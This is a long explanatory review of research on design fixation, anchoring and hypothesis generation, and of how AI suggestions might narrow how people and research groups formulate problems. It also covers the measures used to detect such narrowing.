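# Do AI suggestions fixate how people formulate problems, including in research?

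## What problem formulation and fixation are, and how narrowing is measured

Problem formulation is the part of design, research and other problem solving in which people decide which question they are asking, what would count as an answer and which explanations they will consider. In the slow elevator problem, a common illustration, employees in an office building complain that the elevators are too slow. If the problem is speed, the obvious remedies are a stronger motor, better control software or a new elevator. But the problem may be that waiting is tedious. Wedell-Wedellsborg and Wichmann (2021), in *To solve big issues like climate change*, give the answer an experienced landlord might offer, which is to put mirrors next to the elevator so that people stop noticing the wait. Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, a study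 of the large language models (LLMs) behind today's chatbots, add to the example that faster elevators would be unsafe. A designer who sticks to speed may then conclude that the problem has no solution.

A frame is a way of saying what a problem is about. "Speed" and "waiting" are two frames for the same complaint about an elevator, and each makes some solutions easier to think of and others harder. Someone trying to speed up the elevator has no reason to think of mirrors. Reframing changes what people take the problem to be about, which goes further than rewording it or adding solutions to a list.

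Frames also affect which explanations people consider. Wedell-Wedellsborg and Wichmann write that for decades, corporate leaders often treated the shortage of women at the top as a pipeline problem that would solve itself once enough women held junior posts. They say this let companies ignore other explanations for about a generation. In research, a frame that leaves out a hypothesis (a testable explanation) does so before anyone has collected data.

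AI assistants now take part in problem formulation by suggesting ideas, hypotheses, questions and sometimes whole frames. The concern is that an early suggestion may lead a person to settle on one formulation before considering an alternative.

### Fixation, anchoring and sensible borrowing

Human colleagues can have this effect too. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary team looking for environmentally friendly transport for a city. Someone proposes electric buses, and the team spends an hour on variations, all of them electric vehicles, until an intern who arrived late asks about bicycles.

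Design fixation is unintended adherence to known ideas or examples that limits what a person goes on to consider. The term goes back to David Jansson and Steven Smith, who reported in 1991 that designers who had seen an example solution tended to repeat its features. They described "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts". Crilly and Cardoso (2017), in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, propose a wider working definition, in which an unconscious bias from earlier experience, knowledge or assumptions restricts the search. Their definition covers fixation on one interpretation of a problem as well as on one solution. They also observe that most experiments have studied only the stage where people generate solutions.

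Anchoring, which is related to fixation, is the pull of a starting value or idea on later judgements. For example, a reviewer who hears that a project will take about two years will tend to give an estimate nearer two years than a reviewer who hears nothing. Fixation instead limits the alternatives a person considers, though one suggestion can cause both effects.

Repeating an idea is not necessarily a mistake. Crilly and Cardoso point out that a familiar product may embody years of refinement whose reasons a new designer does not fully know, and that design changes in aerospace or pharmaceuticals can be expensive to test and certify. A narrow, deep search can also save time, and working systematically through the obvious ideas sometimes leads to a creative one. Whether someone is fixated therefore depends on whether they saw other options. A person who keeps an assistant's hypothesis after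 weighing it against two others has adopted it, but they are fixated if they keep it because nothing else came to mind and they don't notice this.

A repeated feature looks the same whether someone copied it without thinking or chose to keep it. Jansson and Smith therefore put flaws in their examples that contradicted the brief, so that copying them could hardly be a considered decision. Later experimenters have mostly counted repetitions and, as Crilly and Cardoso note, often have not checked whether people meant to repeat anything. Checking matters for AI suggestions because many of them are good and a sensible person would keep them.

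### Three claims that need separate evidence

The claim that AI suggestions narrow thinking can mean that people copy suggested solutions. It can also mean that their framing narrows, so they consider fewer accounts of what the problem is. A third possible meaning is convergence, in which the ideas of a group or field grow more alike, whether or not each person's own range of ideas narrows.

Copying a suggestion and narrowing the framing of a problem can easily happen separately. Suppose an assistant suggests a stronger elevator motor. One employee copies the motor into a list that also contains mirrors, which make the wait less boring. Another copies nothing but proposes only ways to speed up the service, such as smarter scheduling, lighter cabins and a second shaft.

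Research ideas can show the same split. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had AI systems generate ideas from sets of five published papers, then used a language model to separate each idea's research question from its methods. About 90% of the ideas contained a method absent from the five papers. Only 10.5% contained a research question absent from them. A study that scored methods alone would have called nearly all of these ideas new. (The ideas came from AI systems, so the figures do not show what happens to people who read them.)

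Convergence doesn't require fixation. If a hundred epidemiologists each add the same excellent hypothesis to their lists, the lists become longer and more alike, and everyone may have acted sensibly. A hundred people who are each stuck on a different idea are all fixated, but as a group they still consider a wide range of ideas.

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, produced this second pattern in a language model. They asked it for fitness product ideas in many separate sessions, each with the persona of a different ordinary person. With the personas, individual variety (the range of one source's ideas) fell because the ideas within a session became more alike, while collective diversity (the range of the whole group's ideas) rose because the sessions differed more from one another.

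Few studies collect evidence on more than one claim. One exception is *Collaborative Fixation in Early Problem Exploration and Ideation Workshops* (Laakso, Björklund and Kirjavainen, 2016), which examined how an early workshop influenced both the problem representations and the solution ideas of student design team members.

### Scores that count ideas

A typical fixation experiment compares people who saw an example with people who did not, and scores what both groups wrote or drew. The most direct score measures copying:

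fixation score = features of the example that reappear in the person's work ÷ features listed for the example

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues used this measure on sketches of chatbot avatars. They listed 14 features of their example, so a sketch that repeated seven would score 0.5. The score depends on who drew up the list and what they included. Such lists also describe solutions, so the employee who proposed a second shaft would score zero against a list of motor features, even while still treating the problem as one of speed. People also produce some of the listed features without seeing the example, and only a comparison group can show how many.

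Fluency is the number of ideas a person produces. Measuring it requires deciding when two ideas are different enough to count separately. In *Axiom-based aggregation functions for calculating variety, novelty, quality and quantity*, Sorensen, Ashworth and colleagues (2026) found no earlier method that adjusted the count for closely related ideas, so a person can inflate it with near-duplicates.

Low fluency, meaning few ideas, is also ambiguous. *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments* (Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed three experiments. In two of them, people who saw no example recorded more ideas, but also more ideas in words alone, while people who saw a detailed example developed their own ideas in more detail. Because adding detail takes time, a shorter list may reflect that time rather than a loss of imagination.

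To measure individual variety, raters first sort everyone's ideas into clusters of similar ones. The version that Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues used is:

individual variety = (clusters that contain the person's ideas − 1) ÷ (all clusters − 1)

The score runs from 0, when all of a person's ideas fall into one cluster, to 1, when they reach every cluster. *Metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness* (Shah, Vargas-Hernandez and Smith, 2003) introduced variety as a check on quantity, because a long list of superficially different ideas doesn't show that someone searched widely. The paper's own formula gives ten points for a difference in physical principle and one for a difference in detail, then divides by the number of ideas. Sorensen and colleagues object that this yields an average, so adding an ordinary idea can lower the score even though the search is no narrower.

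Shah and colleagues also connect variety with the ability to restructure a problem. The connection seems weaker than they suggest, because solutions can vary while the formulation stays the same. Scheduling software, lighter elevator cabins and a second shaft rest on quite different principles, but all of them treat the problem as one of speed.

Originality compares a person with everyone else in the study:

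originality = 1 − (other people with an idea in the same cluster ÷ all other people)

One measure of an idea's originality is the share of other people who did not have it. Shah and colleagues measure what they call novelty in a similar way. In a contest among 46 air-powered vehicles, two travelled on water, so that feature scored (46 − 2) ÷ 46 × 10, or about 9.6 out of ten. Travelling on the ground, as 34 of them did, scored 2.6. Both measures depend on the pool of ideas being compared. A textbook idea gets the top score if nobody else in the pool wrote it down, and when the whole pool has drifted towards one suggestion, a small departure from it looks original.

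These scores can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, four researchers list hypotheses about the same puzzling result under two conditions, alone and with an assistant that suggests hypotheses A, F and K to each of them. They start afresh in each condition, and each letter stands for a distinct hypothesis.

| Researcher | Alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, F, K, B |
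| 2 | A, D, E | A, F, K, D |
| 3 | F, G, H | A, F, K, G |
| 4 | F, I, J | A, F, K, G |

With the assistant, each researcher lists four hypotheses instead of the three they list alone, but the number of distinct hypotheses across the group falls from ten to six. Fluency rises for everyone, and so does individual variety, which goes from (3 − 1) ÷ (11 − 1) = 0.2 to 0.3 if each of the eleven hypotheses in the table is its own cluster. Average originality drops from 0.89 to 0.21, because three quarters of the entries are now on everyone's list. Each researcher could honestly report that the assistant had helped them think more widely. But the group has gained K and lost C, E, H, I and J, so if J is the true explanation, nobody will test it.

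The same table shows how the scores can mislead. If an analyst counted clusters separately for each condition, individual variety would rise from 0.22 alone to 0.6 with the assistant, mostly because the pool of clusters shrinks. The fixation score is a perfect 1 because all three suggestions reappear in every list, even though researchers 1 and 2 had thought of A without help, and researchers 3 and 4 had thought of F.

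### Distances between texts

Sorting by hand is slow, so studies with thousands of ideas usually compare text embeddings instead. A text embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model computes from a text. Each list defines an arrow, and texts with similar meanings tend to have arrows that point in similar directions.

The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles, and cosine distance is 1 minus that number. For *n* ideas with embeddings x₁ to xₙ:

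average pairwise cosine distance = sum of (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)) over all pairs ÷ (n(n − 1) ÷ 2)

Tang and Yang call this average "exploration breadth". It measures individual variety when calculated for one person's ideas and collective diversity when calculated for a group's pooled ideas. It can fall much less than the number of distinct ideas does. If identical hypotheses had distance 0 and any two different ones had distance 1, the four researchers' exploration breadth would fall only from 0.97 to 0.84, although the number of distinct hypotheses fell by 40%.

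The distance may also fail to reflect meaning. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show mathematically that cosine similarity can take arbitrary values in some simple linear models, and they warn that training choices may distort it in larger models too. Deng and colleagues report that, in their own data, two people's nearly identical advice to eat fruit every day had a similarity of only 0.37, while a language model's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope, two different products described in much the same phrasing, reached 0.71. People vary their wording more than language models do, so the measure may exaggerate how much more diverse human ideas are.

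Text length also affects similarity scores. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments to several lengths. With one embedding model, average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150 words, although the comments and their authors were the same. Similarity also rose substantially with a second model, built to compare sentences, but barely changed with a third. Liu had earlier reported that conservative commenters, unlike liberal ones, became more alike after late 2022. That difference disappeared once Liu and Shu controlled for length.

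It is hard to dismiss every embedding result as an artefact of wording. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared human and AI product ideas. The researchers had a language model rephrase all 400 ideas, then measured the similarities again. They concluded that the differences came more from the substance of the ideas than from their style. A finding of convergence is still much stronger when the texts have similar lengths and more than one embedding model produces the same result.

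### Frames, and questions nobody asked

Average cosine distance blends question, method and phrasing into a single number. To measure frames, someone has to separate the question from the rest first. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, split each research idea into a motivation and a method. They then label the motivation with one of seven kinds of gap, such as a contradiction, a missing explanation or a disconnected literature, and compute how evenly a set of ideas spreads over the seven:

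normalised entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all categories) ÷ log₂(number of categories)

Here *p* is the share of ideas in a category. The result is 1 for an even spread across all categories and 0 when every idea has the same label. With seven categories, an even split between two of them gives 0.36. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method, comparing research proposals separately on their problem, motivation, approach and research plan.

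These methods come closer to measuring problem formulation than any count of solutions does, but they are still coarse. Two studies that both address a missing explanation can ask entirely different questions, and an unusual frame may end up under the closest label even if that label fits poorly.

These measures also all rely on what people wrote down, so none directly records a question that nobody thought to ask. If everyone in the building talks about motors, shafts and scheduling, their answers can score high on variety even though nobody mentions waiting. Researchers can infer what is missing only by comparing those answers with the work of people who didn't see the suggestion, with the papers a field went on to publish, or with the view of an outsider like the intern who asked about bicycles. If the comparison group overlooked the same question, the scores will show no loss.

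## Experiments on human-made examples

In their 1991 study, Jansson and Smith set the pattern for most later experiments on fixation. They asked student designers, working alone, to design a rack for carrying bicycles on a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable coffee cup that would not spill. Everyone received a written brief, and some also received a picture of a flawed existing solution.

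Unsigned notes on the paper, 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), list what Jansson and Smith counted. For the bicycle rack, they counted each student's designs, then the number that sat on top of the car, used suction cups or had railings for the tyres. For the spill-proof coffee cup, they counted designs that would leak and designs with straws or mouthpieces, which the brief ruled out. The measuring cup experiment had 31 senior mechanical engineering students, of whom 15 received only the brief and 16 also received the picture.

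Students who had seen a picture repeated its features, including the faulty ones, more often than those who had not. Crilly and Cardoso add that the students did this even after being told to avoid particular features, though such warnings have worked better in some later experiments. Jansson and Smith also sent a similar exercise to 13 professional engineers at a large company in Texas and again reported fixation, but 13 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

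People with no design training also copy examples. In *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving* (2003), Chrysikou and Weisberg gave 89 undergraduates the bicycle rack and coffee cup design problems. Those who saw a faulty example scored higher on five fixation measures, one of which counted flaws that the experimenter had pointed out. The students thought aloud as they worked, which might have changed their approach. In *Following the wrong footsteps* (2005), Chrysikou and Weisberg therefore added an experiment with 60 people who worked without speaking, and who also followed the examples.

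### Familiar solutions that hide better ones

A person's own earlier success can cause fixation, even without an example from someone else. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water using jars of different sizes. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes one problem in which the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The answer is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice.

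Luchins gave volunteers five problems that could all be solved with the same routine, then problems that also had a shorter solution. For example, with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, the routine works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that more than 80% kept using the routine. This was reasonable enough, since the routine still gave the right answer. Luchins then set a problem that only the shorter method could solve, and 64% failed it, compared with 5% of people who had not practised the routine.

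The same three psychologists, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, found this effect in expert chess players and call it the Einstellung or mental-set effect. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010) describes a position with two ways to win. One is a five-move sequence that every good player knows, and the other is less familiar but takes only three moves. The players had to find the shortest win. They all spotted the familiar one quickly and said they were looking for something shorter. In a second version, the researchers moved one bishop, which blocked the familiar win and left the short one intact.

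| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the short win when the familiar one was available | Found it when the familiar one was blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

When the familiar win was on the board, Candidate Masters did no better than average players did without it. This was a drop of about three standard deviations in skill, a gap so large that the weaker player would almost never beat the stronger one.

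To find out why, the researchers tracked the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters. Players who had the familiar win available kept looking at the squares it depended on, even while they believed they were searching for alternatives, and spent little time on the squares that mattered for the shorter win. This is better evidence of unintended fixation than a count of copied features, because it shows that players' attention didn't match what they thought they were doing. The effect persisted after the researchers removed the familiar win. Players who had already worked on the first version took an average of 78 seconds to solve the second, compared with 37 seconds for similar players who had never seen the first.

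People can remain fixated even after learning a better solution. Bilalić and colleagues describe an experiment by Pertti Saariluoma in which 10 of 12 chess players missed two shorter wins because they knew a longer one. After practising one of the shorter wins, the players used it when the position came up again, but they still didn't notice the other.

The effect has limits. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) tested positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided that move, and their attention gradually shifted away from it. Jansson and Smith, by contrast, found that designers copied features that broke the brief. One likely reason for the difference is feedback, since a chess player can work out within a few moves that a blunder loses, while a designer can't test whether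 a sketched cup leaks.

### Whether expertise protects people

In the chess experiments, stronger players were less prone to fixation, though half of the International Masters still missed the short win. The evidence from design is less clear.

Linsey, Tseng and colleagues (2010), in *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design Faculty*, tested people who might have been expected to know better. Their participants were attending a workshop on innovation, and most of them taught or studied engineering design. The task was to invent a device for shelling peanuts quickly in places without electricity, such as parts of Haiti and West Africa. Nine people received only the brief. Twelve also saw a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells, which was expensive, complicated and likely to damage the nuts. (A third group of ten saw the press along with material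 meant to counteract it.)

The 12 who saw only the press produced fewer distinct ideas than the nine who had no example. They reused a larger share of the press's eight component ideas and proposed petrol engines more often. Yet when asked afterwards, they tended to think the example had helped them. The groups were small, but the result still casts doubt on judging a source of suggestions by asking its users whether it was useful.

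In *Understanding Fixation*, Viswanathan and Linsey (2011) repeated the task with 19 undergraduates, nearly all of them mechanical engineers. The faculty had produced more ideas than the students in every condition. Students who saw the example did not use measurably more of its features than students who had not seen it. Viswanathan and Linsey conclude that experts fixate more than novices, but their data can't really support this. Different raters scored the faculty and the students, and when the two raters' scores were compared, they differed by 55% on the use of example features. Viswanathan and Linsey warn that this may have biased the comparison.

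A person's field may matter as much as their experience. In *Design and other types of fixation* (1996), Purcell and Gero reviewed their experiments on when designers fixate. The main contrast, as Viswanathan and Linsey summarise it, is that mechanical engineers fixated on the examples and industrial designers did not. *Fixation Effects* (1993), which reports an earlier experiment by Purcell, Williams and colleagues, found fixation only when designers came from the same discipline as Jansson and Smith's participants and saw the same picture as them. A second picture had no effect on designers from any discipline.

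Purcell and colleagues suggest that an example fixates designers only if it uses principles from their own area of expertise. That would explain why a mechanical example holds a mechanical engineer's attention, but not why Chrysikou and Weisberg's untrained undergraduates also copied. According to *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* (Perttula and Liikkanen, 2006), the undergraduates reproduced physical details, while Purcell's designers mostly took over the underlying principles. If so, expertise changes what people copy, and a list of visible features could miss much of what experts borrow.

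### Ideas people would have had anyway

The students who used the press's features without seeing the press illustrate a serious problem for fixation research. Experimenters often choose ordinary solutions as examples, and people think of ordinary solutions first, so someone who draws a pump after seeing one might have drawn a pump anyway.

The remedy is to subtract the rate at which people produce each feature unprompted. Suppose, in an invented experiment, that 20 people see a device for watering houseplants and another 20 do not. The device has four listed features:

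| Feature | People who used it after seeing the example | People who used it without seeing the example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate water tank | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Timer | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Electric pump | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Ice that melts into the soil | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The first group's average fixation score is 52 ÷ 80, or 0.65. The second group, which never saw the example, scores 42 ÷ 80, or 0.525. Only the difference of 0.125 is evidence that the example had an effect, and more than half of that difference comes from the ice.

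Unusual features are therefore the most informative. Common features can also hide an effect. In the second group, 17 people thought of a tank unprompted, so the example could raise that number only a little.

Jansson and Smith's main finding still holds after this correction because they compared their groups in this way. The result for engineering faculty also holds. The correction casts more doubt on the claim that examples make people search less widely, which Perttula and Liikkanen designed an experiment to test.

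In one experiment, 16 mechanical engineering students had 20 minutes to think of ways to water houseplants automatically while the owner was away. Half saw four varied examples: water bags on a stand, an ice cube in a temperature-controlled bag, a pot with a built-in water container and an electric pump with a timer. All the students thought aloud as they worked.

The two groups covered about the same number of solution categories, with an average of 12.88 for students who had examples and 13.00 for those who didn't. The examples' features did not appear significantly more often in the ideas of students who had seen them. Pumps, for instance, appeared in 9% of their ideas and 14% of the other group's. With eight students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate amount of copying.

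The groups differed only when Perttula and Liikkanen left out categories already in the examples. The averages were then 6.00 with examples and 13.00 without. Perttula and Liikkanen argue that examples already give some of the easy answers, so people who see them have fewer left to add. This explanation differs from unconscious copying.

However, the second group's average did not change, although its members had also proposed pumps, timers and separate tanks. Perttula and Liikkanen therefore seem to have removed the examples' categories only from the first group's totals. That makes sense for measuring how much people add to what they have seen, but the gap doesn't show that the first group explored half as much.

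The recordings also show that repetition is often deliberate. Students in both groups openly built on earlier ideas more than half the time. A designer who has found a workable tank, for example, may keep it and change only how water reaches the plant. In 13 cases, a student mentioned an example just before proposing a new part of a solution, so the examples prompted some ideas as well as pre-empting others.

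### When examples help

*Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) is a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples and covered fewer categories, but their ideas were more novel on average. Solutions that copied more from the examples also tended to be of higher quality.

These findings fit together if an example leads people to explore one area in depth. Someone who sees an unusual way of watering plants may spend the whole session on it and never consider a pump. Their ideas will fall into few categories, but other people are unlikely to have had the same ideas.

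Novelty and quality improved more with fewer and less common examples, and most with a single uncommon one. If everyone in a group sees the same uncommon example, though, their ideas may still converge.

Seeing more examples may still be better for avoiding fixation on any one of them. Perttula and Liikkanen argue that two or more different solutions should make it easier to see that the problem has several possible models. A single example that helps someone develop one good idea may be a poor choice for someone who needs to survey the alternatives.

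The effect of an example's distance from the problem is less settled. Sio and colleagues suggest that an uncommon example works by moving the search for ideas into a remote area. Linsey and colleagues review two experiments that address distance more directly. In one, people who saw examples from the problem's own domain drew fewer analogies from distant domains. In the other, information that closely resembled the problem influenced people even if they received it before starting work, but relevant information with no obvious resemblance helped only once they had started. A distant example may therefore not help people until they know what they need from it.

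### Why the results differ

*Inspiration and fixation* (Vasconcelos and Crilly, 2016) reviewed 25 experiments and found that researchers had manipulated 14 variables. Although the experiments had a similar basic design, their methods and results varied widely. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the examples, since a common solution gives people less new information than an uncommon one.

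Perttula and Liikkanen suggest that examples have less influence when alternatives are easy to think of, as they were in the plant-watering task. Their students also produced more ideas than participants in earlier experiments, and copying may fade once people get past their first few ideas. If so, experiments that stop after three or four sketches would show more fixation than those that continue.

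Instructions can increase or reduce copying. Perttula and Liikkanen told students not to replicate the examples unchanged, which may have reduced copying. In one experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues reanalysed, the researchers introduced a picture of an adjustable bicycle as an example of how participants should present their ideas. Some participants may reasonably have taken this as a hint about what to draw.

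### From a fixed picture to an AI assistant

The copying effect probably carries over to AI suggestions in some form, since it has appeared with pictures, practised routines and well-known chess moves. People probably also misjudge how AI suggestions affect their thinking, since chess players thought they were looking for alternatives when they were not, and engineering faculty thought a harmful example had helped. So a user's report that an assistant broadened their thinking is weak evidence that it did.

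An adequate suggestion may fixate people more than a bad one. Chess players dropped a familiar move when they could see that it lost, but kept returning to one that won too slowly. An AI research assistant that proposes a plausible hypothesis gives its user no such reason to look further. If most people in the field would have thought of the same hypothesis, the houseplant results suggest that much of the overlap between the assistant's list and the user's would have occurred anyway.

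Unlike the fixed pictures in the classic experiments, an AI assistant can offer ten alternatives, respond to objections or criticise its own first answer. It can also spend an hour helping someone elaborate that answer. The classic experiments can't show which of these effects is larger. Their tasks were also short, from ten minutes for the adjustable bicycle to 45 for the peanut sheller, and most participants were students. A researcher may work on a question for months, during which colleagues and failed experiments can force a change of mind.

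These experiments are good evidence that people copy solutions and miss better ones. Their largest gap is that they provide little evidence about whether an example changes what people think the problem is, because the problem was set in advance. Jansson and Smith's students received a brief that asked for a cup, and the chess players knew that they had to find the shortest win.

There are a few accounts of fixation in real projects. *Creativity and fixation in the real world* (Crilly, 2019) recounts the case of Kenneth Grange, an industrial designer who worked on a new British train. The engineers were used to building locomotives and carriages separately, and a locomotive needs buffers to push carriages around a yard. The new train was permanently coupled and would never do this, yet the design still had buffers. They came off only after Grange questioned what they were for, and the chief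 engineer acknowledged that the team had overlooked this.

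## Theories of why a suggestion narrows later thinking

Psychologists have described several ways one idea can make others less likely to occur to someone. The first idea may bring related ideas to mind and block unrelated ones. People may also start their search from it, move away in small steps, and stop early. Or it may be good enough that looking for another doesn't seem worth the effort.

Suppose an epidemiologist wants to know why asthma has become more common in a town, and an AI assistant suggests traffic fumes. Each mechanism makes her less likely to consider damp housing, but what would help her depends on the mechanism.

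### How one memory blocks another

Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *How the group affects the mind*, describe coming up with ideas as a repeated two-stage search of memory. As Luo and Toubia (2015) explain in *Improving Online Idea Generation Platforms and Customizing the Task Structure*, a person first assembles a search cue from earlier ideas or parts of the problem definition. The cue activates an "image", a concept with its features and associations. The image of a hotel, for instance, includes rooms and a lobby, and may lead to the image of a restaurant. The person then produces ideas by combining the image's features or applying them to something new, and the search begins again with a new cue.

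If "traffic fumes" is part of the epidemiologist's next cue, it will activate ideas of roads and engines, which may lead her to diesel exhaust and then brake dust. Each of these can become another cue, and none leads to damp housing. A suggestion that changed how she defined the problem could have a wider effect. If she rewrote her question as "What has changed in the town's outdoor air?", every later search would start from outdoor air.

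A suggestion brings related ideas to mind easily, and research on part-list cuing helps to explain why it also makes unrelated ones harder to reach. In a typical experiment, people study a list of words and later try to recall it, and some of them receive a few of the words as reminders. Those who receive reminders usually recall fewer of the remaining words than those who receive none.

Lehmer and Bäuml (2018), in *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing*, review three explanations for why reminding people of some words on a list can make them recall fewer of the others. The reminders may keep coming to mind in place of the other words (blocking), recalling them may suppress the other words (inhibition), or they may interrupt the order in which the person had planned to recall the list (strategy disruption). No single explanation fits all the results. When people have formed strong links between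 the words, their memory recovers once the experimenter takes the reminders away, as strategy disruption would imply. When the links are weak, the impairment tends to persist. By analogy, a researcher who closes the AI assistant might recover a well-organised line of thought but not a loose set of hunches.

Reminders can also help. With weakly linked lists, they impaired recall after a few minutes but improved it after 48 hours, probably by bringing back the original context. The same suggestion might therefore interrupt a researcher in mid-thought but help one returning to a problem after a weekend.

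Recalling a list is much simpler than forming a hypothesis. Part-list cuing also occurs when people draw on general knowledge, which is closer to what researchers do. But it explains only why the epidemiologist fails to retrieve an idea she already has, and some hypotheses have never occurred to anyone before.

### Small steps from a starting point

Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, start from the fact that people can't list every possible explanation. They propose that people sample explanations one after another. If someone supplies a hypothesis, the search starts there. Otherwise it starts from a hypothesis drawn at random, with common ones more likely. The person then thinks of an alternative, usually one close to the current hypothesis, and compares the two:

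chance of moving to the alternative = plausibility of the alternative ÷ plausibility of the current hypothesis (or 1, if the alternative is more plausible)

If traffic fumes seem four times as plausible as damp housing, the epidemiologist will move to damp housing only a quarter of the times it occurs to her. If the assistant had instead suggested something implausible, such as a change in the town's diet, she would move on at once. People therefore consider fewer alternatives after a good suggestion than after a poor one. With unlimited steps, a person would visit every hypothesis in proportion to its probability, wherever they began. The starting point biases people because thinking takes time and effort, so they stop early.

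*Where do hypotheses come from?* opens with the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who at first believed, like most of his contemporaries, that planets move in perfect circles. He tried several alternatives, including an oval that he rejected, and took another seven years to arrive at the ellipse.

*Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2016) applies a similar idea to how people learn about cause and effect, with learners revising their picture one causal link at a time. The more links they reconsider, the less the result depends on where they started. But a learner who accepts only improvements can get stuck on a hypothesis that no single change would improve, even if changing several links would lead to a better one.

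Dasgupta and colleagues tested part of their account by telling 59 people about one object in a scene and asking how likely the scene was to contain certain others. For example, people told that there was a table might estimate the chance that there was also something beginning with C. Their estimates were higher when the question included likely examples, such as a chair, and lower when it included unlikely ones, such as a cannon. In the model, the estimates are lower because people who start from a cannon soon move on to other things, many of which don't begin with C.

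In a second experiment, with 180 people, unlikely examples again lowered the estimates, but likely ones did not raise them. Participants gave probabilities and did not list what they had considered, so any change in the number of alternatives is inferred. The model that Dasgupta and colleagues fitted to the results could jump to any hypothesis, so the experiments do not test whether people move between hypotheses in small steps. That assumption is based on anchoring and on other studies of how people search their memories.

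*Diagnostic hypothesis generation and human judgment* (Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues, 2008) presents an earlier model, HyGene. In HyGene, people retrieve hypotheses from memory because the present case resembles earlier ones, as when a doctor recalls what previous patients with the same symptoms had. They can keep only a few hypotheses in mind at once, and a suggestion would presumably take up one of these places whether it was good or bad. Dasgupta and colleagues object that in models of this kind, the quality of the hypotheses a person already has does not affect whether that person generates more.

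The sampling model requires someone to specify the hypotheses first. Dasgupta and colleagues use eight diseases in their main illustration, which can occur in 256 combinations. If the true cause isn't a disease, no number of sampling steps will reach it. So the model can explain why people search narrowly within a frame, but not how they choose the frame.

### Ten researchers on a line

A toy model shows how much a starting point can matter. In it, hypotheses lie along a line, with similar ones next to each other and all equally plausible. A person starts at one hypothesis, takes four steps and stops. Each step is equally likely to go left or right.

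There are 16 equally likely routes. Six end where they began, eight end two places away and two end four places away, so the average distance from the start is (6 × 0 + 8 × 2 + 2 × 4) ÷ 16 = 1.5. The chance of finishing within two places of the start is 14 in 16. Searching for longer helps slowly, since 16 steps would raise the average distance to only about 3.1.

Now compare ten people who start from their own ideas, spaced ten places apart, with ten who all start from one suggestion:

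| Average number of different hypotheses | Own ideas | One shared suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Considered by each person | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Considered by the ten people together | 33.8 | 7.4 |
| On which the ten people finish | 10 | 3.8 |

Each person searches equally widely in both conditions, so they would have no reason to feel that the suggestion had limited them. But with the suggestion, people's searches converge, and the group as a whole considers 78% fewer hypotheses.

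Real researchers start closer together than this. If seven of the ten would have begun with the same obvious hypothesis without the assistant, the group would have considered about 17 hypotheses between them. The shared suggestion would then reduce that number by about ten instead of 26.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a shared starting point would matter in practice. Averaging several guesses from one person reduces error, but less than averaging guesses from different people. Dasgupta and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simulation of 24 people by starting each new guess where the same person's previous one had ended. Ten people who start from the same suggestion may also make related errors, although the simulation did not test this.

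### When an adequate answer ends the search

It is worth continuing to search only if:

chance of finding something better × how much better it would be > cost of searching

Suppose the epidemiologist's own best hypothesis is worth four points out of ten to her, and she thinks another day of reading has a 30% chance of turning up one worth eight. The expected gain is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points, so if she values a day of her time at half a point, she should keep reading. If the assistant then offers a hypothesis worth seven, the same discovery would gain her only one point, so the expected gain falls to 0.3 and she should stop. Fluent writing could have the same effect if it made a hypothesis worth five seem worth seven.

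People do seem to weigh effort against results in roughly this way. Keating (2019), in *The time-course and quality of ideation*, found that people deciding when to leave one idea-generation task for the next considered both how quickly ideas were coming and whether they had completed a sub-goal. An assistant's list of five hypotheses might look like a completed sub-goal. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* (2010), a review of three decades of research, reports that people choosing among ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones. A workable suggestion may therefore be enough to satisfy them.

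An assistant could also keep people generating ideas for longer. In Nijstad and Stroebe's model, failed attempts to produce an idea help determine when people give up. Someone whose assistant can always supply another idea may rarely fail this way, but many of the extra ideas will come from the assistant.

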